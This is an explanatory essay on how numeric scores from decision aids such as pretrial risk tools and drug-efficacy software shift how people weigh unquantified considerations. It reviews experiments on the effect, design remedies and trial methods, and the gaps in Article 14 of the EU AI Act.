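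In a sample of 602 adults chosen to represent the United States, the format of the scores shifted the choice between the two charities by 30 points. Participants also rated their ease with numbers from 1 to 6 and took a short test of numerical ability. The effect was about 10 points larger for each extra point of self-rated ease, but it did not vary measurably with test scores. Chang and colleagues conclude that discomfort with numbers seems to protect people from the effect. Comfort with numbers can't be randomly assigned, so something else about these people could be responsible. If the pattern holds more widely, doctors and analysts who are comfortable with numbers may be more susceptible than the average patient.

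Difficulty of comparison may also help explain why mock jurors give statistics too little weight. Hans's *Juries Judging Science* lists statistical information and probability estimates among the kinds of evidence jurors find most challenging. A one-in-a-thousand match is precise but hard to weigh against a neighbour's account of a quarrel, and the juror has no second option with its own number for comparison.

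### Other explanations

People might assume that someone measured a feature because it matters. Häubl and Murray favoured this kind of explanation for the tent shoppers. Chang and colleagues tested it by showing 500 people the layout of a restaurant listing with the values left blank. One version was set up to show cost in dollars and distance in footprint symbols, and the other to show distance in minutes and cost in cash symbols. They then asked people whether cost or distance mattered more.

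When people expected cost to be shown as a number, 72.4% said it was the more important factor, compared with 76.4% when they expected distance to be the number. Given the margin of error, expecting a numeric cost could have raised that share by about 4 points at most. In a separate experiment with real values in the listings, the format shifted restaurant choices by 26 points. An assumption that the numeric factor matters more therefore cannot explain much of the effect for restaurants. Most people know how much they mind a long journey to dinner, but the assumption might still influence people who have no settled view of what matters, such as a clinician who is new to a type of drug.

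People may also misjudge differences they see in pictures, but this can account for only a small part of the shift in choices found in an experiment in the supplement. Before choosing between two conference venues, some participants had to say whether the gap between two numbers was the same size as the gap between two bars. The gaps were equal, and 77.6% of these participants said so, while 15.6% thought the numeric gap was larger and 6.8% thought it was smaller. Across the whole experiment, the format shifted choices by about 29 points, and answering the question beforehand did not measurably reduce this.

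The case for a weight shift is stronger in Chang and colleagues' experiment than in Green and Chen's, because Chang and colleagues asked their own participants what they believed about the gap. Most held the same correct belief whichever feature had the number.

People may also have given less value to what was described in words, rather than more to what had a number. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, found that people value an uncertain option less when its likelihood is given in words, even if they translate the words into the intended percentage. In the promotion experiment, an engineer who was "highly likely" to stay could have lost some appeal in this way. When everything was in words, both engineers would have lost appeal, which fits the similar choices of the two uniform groups. This does not explain the results of the experiments that used bars and icons. Chang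 and colleagues leave open whether people overrate what has a number or neglect what does not. Either would move a choice in the same direction, because only the ratio between weights matters in a weighted sum.

All 21 experiments come from the same four researchers, and no independent group appears to have published a direct replication or critique by December 2026. Katherine Milkman, one of the four, says in Wharton's *How Numbers Drive Behavioral Decision Making* that the effect may not be universal, because they have seen it in a culture where people are used to numeric scores for everything from restaurants to newborn babies.

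### From hotel listings to AI tools

Many AI tools produce the mix of numbers and words that these experiments created on purpose. Green and Chen's participants, for example, saw risk as a percentage but read about liberty in a written tutorial. Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers* mentions treatment for terminal cancer, where life expectancy is easy to put into numbers and quality of life is not. A tool that predicts survival would reinforce that imbalance.

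The promotion experiment gives a rough idea of how large the shift could be. An official may have both considerations in words until a tool puts one of them into numbers. The matching comparison is between the group that saw only words and the two mixed groups, which each saw one number. That shift was about 11 points in either direction. The 22-point difference between the two mixed groups is larger because it adds together the shifts towards each engineer.

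However, none of these experiments involved advice from a machine. The numbers were part of the description of a hotel or an employee. Child-protection workers gave less weight to the software's scores because they knew what it had left out, and a hotel guest has no such reason to give less weight to a price. Other users might trust a number more because a computer produced it. The experiments do not show which reaction would be more common in a clinic or a court.

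Chang and colleagues also tried to give every group the same information, whereas a useful tool gives clinicians new information. Participants made small errors in both directions when reading the icons and bars. An estimate that improves on what the clinician already knew should have some extra influence. The experiments isolate the part of a number's influence that better information cannot justify. A hospital's prescribing records would mix the two kinds of influence.

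Officials also tend to decide about one person at a time, whereas most of the experiments put two options side by side. One experiment in the supplement asked people whether they would book a single hotel. They were more likely to book the expensive hotel when its rating was numeric than when its price was (72.4% against 40.2%). The format made no clear difference for the cheap hotel. The effect can therefore occur without a second option on the page, but it may not always.

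Most participants were members of the public who spent two or three minutes on an online survey, and few of the choices raised a moral question. Chang and colleagues suggest that the effect could disappear or reverse when putting a number on something feels distasteful, as it may in ethical trade-offs. Someone deciding whether to jail a defendant or remove a child from home might then lean on the written account because the percentage seems too crude. None of their experiments tested such a decision.

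## Design responses and how they have performed

Researchers have tested few remedies for their effect on how people weigh different factors. One is a uniform format, which avoided the distortion that mixing words and numbers caused in the promotion experiment. Most other work on remedies is about over-reliance, where people believe a tool when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, sorts these remedies into those that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help people understand how reliable the system is. Neither kind is aimed at shifts in how people weigh factors.

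In 2021, Green and Chen left open whether any way of presenting a risk score could improve people's predictions without changing how they weigh risk. Several designs could help, but few of the experiments on them measured how people weighed different factors.

### Predicting more outcomes and asking for the weights

The most direct remedy is to make the aid cover more of the decision. Software could predict the efficacy, side effects and cost of each drug, ask the patient how much each of these matters to her, and combine the answers into a total for each drug. Patient decision aids, which are booklets, videos or web pages that set out the options and their likely effects, often already ask patients to rate how much they care about each effect. Of the many randomised trials of these aids, some check whether the treatment a patient chose fits the values she stated. That check comes closer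 than a comparison of accuracy to measuring how patients weigh the effects, because the standard is the patient's own ratings.

Designs for AI decision support usually don't help people work out how each option would affect those with a stake in the decision. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, compared five approaches against six criteria for good support, one of which was whether the tool gives this help. None of them met that criterion, including the approach Miller himself proposes.

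Asking people how much weight they give each factor can also change those weights, as the shopping assistant's questions seem to have done in the tent experiment. A drug tool that asked about efficacy, cost and side effects might lead a patient to forget that she drives for a living and can't take anything that makes her drowsy. Adding factors to a tool reduces what it omits, but it will always leave some considerations out.

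The designer's weights can also replace the user's, as they did in the single score for drug insurance. Letting people adjust the weights only partly prevents this, because the software has to start from some setting. Suppose it opens with weights of 0.7 for efficacy, 0.1 for cost and 0.2 for fit, and the clinician's own weights are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. If she moves each weight only a quarter of the way towards her own, drugs A and B tie at 6.5. If she moves them any less, A wins, although B is the better choice by her own weights.

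A safer design would ask about the actual trade-off, so that users don't have to interpret abstract weights, which mean nothing without their scales. For example, the software could ask a patient whether she would accept weekly injections and pay $40 more a month to raise her chance of recovery from 50% to 60%.

This remedy requires good data on every outcome and makes consultations longer. It also suits decisions where the person affected can set the weights, as when a patient decides how much injections matter. A judge cannot let a defendant decide how much his liberty counts, so the weights for bail would have to come from the law or a public body. Writing them down would be controversial, but it would make visible a choice that a risk score might otherwise change unnoticed.

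### Telling people what the model has left out

A simpler remedy is to keep the tool as it is and make clear what information it does not use. Whether this helps depends on how people use that knowledge. Jones and Brown (2002), in *The division of labor between human and computer*, gave people a model's advice together with information that the model had not used. Ideally, people would leave the modelled information to the model, think about the rest, and adjust the advice accordingly. People with the knowledge needed for this strategy were no more likely to follow it than people without that knowledge. Some ignored the advice, and others spent their effort evaluating it.

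Jones, Wheeler and colleagues (2006) continued this work in *Understanding and attenuating decision bias in the use of model advice*, where they call the ideal "divide-and-conquer". In their first study, people weighed the advice and the information the model had left out, but they also weighed the information it had already used, which made their judgements worse.

Suppose software puts a patient's chance of responding to a drug at 60%, after adding five points because she is young. A clinician who raises the figure to 65% because the patient is young has counted her age twice. But a clinician who knows that the patient often forgets her tablets, which the software does not take into account, has a good reason to lower the figure.

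In their second study, a combination of instruction and a software feature moved people closer to the ideal, and judgements improved as they came closer. People still seem to fall short with newer tools. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes a recent study in which people used good advice less than they could have.

The ideal's weakness is that it assumes the model handles its own information correctly. When a software fault in Allegheny County displayed wrong scores, screeners' habit of forming their own view of the case protected them. An agency that trained its staff to rely completely on the model for the facts it covers would need another way to catch such faults.

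These studies also use "weight" more narrowly than the term "weight shift" implies. They measure how much each piece of information influences an estimate of one quantity, and judge people by the estimate's accuracy. The strategy extends naturally to choices between competing values. A clinician could accept the efficacy score and use the time she saves to consider cost and the patient's wishes. That would protect her against narrowed attention, but it would not settle how much the patient's wishes should count.

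### Reminding people during the task

In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) tested reminders about information that a model lacks. They asked 664 people to predict the sale prices of houses in an unnamed American town. Participants saw eight facts about each house and a model's prediction. The researchers had withheld three of these facts from the model (the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the materials and finish), which cut its accuracy from about 81% to 70%.

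One group got no reminders. Another learned at the start which three facts the model lacked. A third learned this too, and also saw those facts highlighted for every house. Everyone practised on 12 houses, learning the true price each time, and then predicted the prices of 12 more without feedback.

Many participants with a lot of experience browsing houses had tended to dismiss the model, but with constant reminders, their predictions followed a combination of the model's figure and the three missing facts much more closely. One described starting from the model's prediction and then adjusting it for bathrooms and materials, which is close to the divide-and-conquer strategy. However, there were only about 170 experienced participants across three groups, so a few people with erratic answers could have affected this comparison.

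The reminders did not reliably improve accuracy. On average, people's estimates were closer to the true price than the model's by about $17,500 without reminders, $15,600 with the single reminder and $20,200 with constant reminders. The difference between constant reminders and none could be due to chance. Among less experienced people, the single reminder slightly increased errors. Holstein and colleagues suspect that it made these participants distrust the model without showing them how to correct it.

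They also think the task may have been too easy for reminders to make much difference. With only eight facts and immediate feedback during practice, most people worked out for themselves that bathrooms and materials mattered. Reminders might help a child-protection worker more, because she has hundreds of facts to consider and may wait months to learn how a case turned out.

But the missing information is also harder to list in her work, because much of it consists of impressions, such as how frightened a caller sounded. Holstein and colleagues warn that telling people to attend to such impressions could strengthen their prejudices, for example when a doctor misreads the emotions of a patient from another culture.

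The experiment measured the weight people gave to facts about a house, all of which were relevant to its price. A reminder about values would be different, such as a note to a judge that the score leaves out the defendant's job and family. This could restore attention to liberty, or it could work like the questions in the tent experiment and add weight to whichever considerations the designer named. Researchers could test this by adding a group with such a reminder to an experiment that varies a drug's price and the patient's wishes.

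### Forming a view before seeing the estimate

An agency could hold back a score until the decision-maker has formed her own view, as the teams in Douglas County did. In 2019, Green and Chen tested this and other ways of presenting a score in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. Asking people to make a prediction before seeing the score modestly improved accuracy and fairness, but explanations and feedback did not improve performance. Under every version, people misjudged both their own accuracy and the score's, and responded to the score in racially biased ways.

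Asking people to make their own judgement first can make them too attached to it. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which radiologists who judged an image first were less likely to use the software's advice, even though the software was more accurate. Miller also describes experiments in which designs that made people engage before accepting advice reduced over-reliance a little but did not significantly improve performance, and participants liked those designs least.

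All these experiments measured predictions or reliance, not how much weight people gave each consideration. To keep the scores from shifting those weights, a clinician would have to write down her priorities, as well as her guess about efficacy, before seeing the scores. Even that might not be enough, because Green and Chen's 2021 survey suggests that people may not act on the priorities they state.

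The written priorities would be more useful if the software compared them with the final choice. If the clinician had recorded weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 and then chosen drug A, the software could show that drug B scores 6.8 by those weights and A only 5.6. She could then switch to B or decide that her weights were wrong. A trial of this design would measure weights directly, since each clinician would have supplied her own standard in advance.

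### Giving evidence in place of a recommendation

Miller proposes a larger change, which he calls evaluative AI. He imagines two friends who give advice. Bluster always tells you what to choose and defends that choice, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives evidence for and against it. Most decision software works like Bluster, and Miller wants it to work like Prudence. For a suspicious patch of skin, the software might narrow seven possible diagnoses to three and let the doctor choose which to examine. It would list the evidence for and against each one without recommending a diagnosis.

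Le and colleagues tested the idea with 302 members of the public, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Their software measured evidence by how much more common a feature is in one price band than in the others. If a high construction rating were three times as common among high-priced houses as among the rest, it would count as evidence for a high price. One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the recommendation. A third saw the evidence for and against all three price bands, which is the evaluative design.

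| | Recommendation and its evidence | Evidence only | Evidence on every band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Error in stated likelihoods (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The evaluative design cut over-reliance substantially, made people's answers a little better and took no more time. But the researchers chose the 12 houses so that the model was wrong about half of them. Compared with the recommendation, the evaluative design lowered agreement with wrong predictions by about 21 percentage points and raised disagreement with right ones by about 7. If those rates held for a more accurate model, the design would produce more correct answers only if the model were wrong at least 24% of the time. Even that figure assumes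 that everyone who rejected a wrong prediction then found the right answer. People might well behave differently with a more reliable model, but the result does not show that hospitals should drop recommendations from a tool that is right nine times in ten.

The evidence itself could also mislead people. In a smaller follow-up, Le and colleagues asked 95 people to explain their answers. For one house, the evidence pointed strongly to a medium price when the true price was high, and everyone in the evaluative group chose medium.

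The follow-up also found that people in that group relied more on the software's evidence and less on their own background knowledge. This may be good when predicting a price, but it is a concern when an aid covers only part of a decision. A screen full of evidence about whether each drug will work could hold the clinician's attention on efficacy longer than a single score would.

The method also cannot simply include the omitted considerations. It measures how strongly a fact supports a hypothesis that is true or false, such as "this drug will work", and the drug's price is not evidence of whether it will work. Including price would require the hypothesis "this drug is the best choice for this patient", and there is no record of the right answers for a model to learn from.

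Miller accepts that evaluative AI is unlikely to reduce mental effort and recommends it for infrequent decisions with serious consequences. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) adds that people may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. This drawback did not appear in the short house-price task, but it probably would for a child-protection team with 12 minutes for each report.

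### Putting every consideration in the same form

Chang and colleagues' promotion experiment involved no machine advice, but it is better evidence on how people weight considerations than anything available for reminders or evaluative AI. It suggests that a tool should present all the considerations as numbers or all of them as words, though both options have drawbacks.

If a decision aid expresses everything as a number, its designers have to invent numbers for considerations such as liberty. A hardship rating of 7 out of 10 would look as solid as a 40% risk of rearrest, although the rating depends on someone's opinion of what a point of hardship is. Using only words loses information, because a clinician who reads that two drugs are both "likely" to work cannot see that one is clearly better. Sometimes this loss is harmless, as with the blood cancer treatments, where calling them all "very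 effective" would stop a tiny difference from deciding the choice. Designers could therefore use words where the predicted difference is too small to matter and numbers where it is large.

### Testing the person together with the tool

None of these designs is certain to work, so an agency needs to test whichever one it chooses. More than 100 civil rights and social justice organisations have warned that pretrial scores, by emphasising risk, will lead judges to treat defendants more harshly. Green and Chen want governments to investigate such concerns before they adopt a tool, because field data reveal a problem only after the tool has affected many people. They propose studying lay people in the laboratory first, then professionals in the laboratory, and then professionals at work. They also want the public to have a chance to debate the likely effects.

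A trial's measures matter as much as its timing. If decisions are scored for accuracy, merciful ones count as errors, so a trial meant to detect whether an aid changes how people weigh considerations has to vary the considerations the aid omits, or at least record them.

Repeated use complicates such trials, and *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) covers how to design experiments that account for it. A judge who sees scores in the morning may still focus mainly on risk in the afternoon, when she decides cases without them. Comparing her morning and afternoon cases would then underestimate the shift. Researchers can reduce this problem by randomly choosing which judges see scores, or in which weeks a judge sees them.

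### Looking for a shift in an agency's own records

Green and Chen do not say how an agency should watch for a shift after adopting a tool, but a court could do much of this with its own records. For several months before launch, it would have the software score every defendant without showing anyone the results. This would give the court the earlier scores that Virginia lacked. After launch, it would keep hiding the score in a random share of cases, to separate the tool's effect from that of changes in the law or the types of crime.

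The court would also need to record at least one omitted consideration before each decision, such as whether the defendant looks after a sick relative. An analyst could then fit

log-odds of detention = a + b × score + c × carer + v × (d + e × score + f × carer)

Here carer is 1 for a defendant who looks after a relative and 0 for anyone else, and v is 1 if the judge saw the score. The value of c is how much being a carer counts when the score is hidden, and f is how much that changes when the score is visible.

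Suppose that, when the score is hidden, judges detain half of the non-carers who score 6 out of 10. If c is −0.9, they detain about 29% of carers with the same score. If f is +0.45 and the rate for non-carers stays at 50%, showing judges the score raises the carers' rate to about 39%. This reduces the leniency that carers receive from 21 percentage points to 11.

Better information about risk would not easily explain that fall. If the score only improved judges' beliefs about risk, their decisions would depend less on guesswork, and the effect of being a carer would tend to become clearer. This argument works only if the recorded consideration is only weakly related to risk. A job is a poor choice, because judges without a score may treat it both as a reason for mercy and as a sign that the defendant will return to court. If the score already takes the job into account, judges who are given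 the score may rightly stop using the job as a sign of risk. The job would then have less influence on their decisions, even though they valued it as much as before as a reason for mercy.

The court could check beliefs separately by using Green and Chen's design. It would ask some judges to estimate the risk in old cases they had not decided, half of them with the score and half without.

Small courts would have to pool their records to detect the fall from 21 points to 11. If one defendant in ten is a carer and the score is hidden in half of the cases, an 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 8,000 cases. The randomised trial of a pretrial score covered 1,891. Hiding the score in a smaller share of cases would require an even larger total.

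Recording whether someone is a carer takes time and may remind judges to consider it. The reminder would affect cases both with and without the score, so the comparison would remain fair, although it might understate the shift in courts that keep no such record. Judges may also object. Green and Chen cite research in which judges resisted risk scores partly because they disliked the idea of the tools monitoring them. A court could ease this concern by reporting results only for judges as a group. The results would show whether the weights had changed, but the legislature or the senior judges would still have to decide whether the old weights were better.

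### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limitations, stay aware of the danger of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

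These duties do not yet apply. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, but an amendment postponed them a few days beforehand, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as credit assessment, law enforcement and the administration of justice, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, including medical devices. Most systems on the market before the relevant date will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, but those meant for public authorities will still have to comply.

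Article 14 mentions automation bias but not shifts in the weight people give to different considerations. An overseer could have every ability the article lists and make none of the mistakes it describes, yet still shift her weights. For example, a judge might understand how a risk score works, interpret a score of 40% correctly, know about automation bias and feel free to override the score, but still give liberty less weight than she did before she had the score.

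The article could be read more broadly. Its general aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and liberty is a fundamental right. The duty to let people understand a system's limitations could also cover the considerations it ignores. In that case, a developer would have to tell a court that the score leaves out hardship to the defendant's family. But when Holstein and colleagues tested similar warnings about missing facts, the warnings changed how people used the information without reliably improving their predictions.

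The duties on organisations that use these systems have a similar gap. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these organisations must still ensure that the people overseeing high-risk systems are competent. A court could meet this duty by training judges to spot wrong scores, without addressing how much weight they give to correct ones. Green and Chen argue that laws often rely on human oversight as a safeguard against algorithms, but that this oversight rarely works as intended.

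The Act's rules on monitoring may be a better place to address weight shifts. Developers of high-risk systems must plan how to monitor them after sale, and under the amendment they no longer have to follow a European Commission template. They could plan to compare decisions made with and without the score, but they would need the cooperation of the court or hospital that holds the records.
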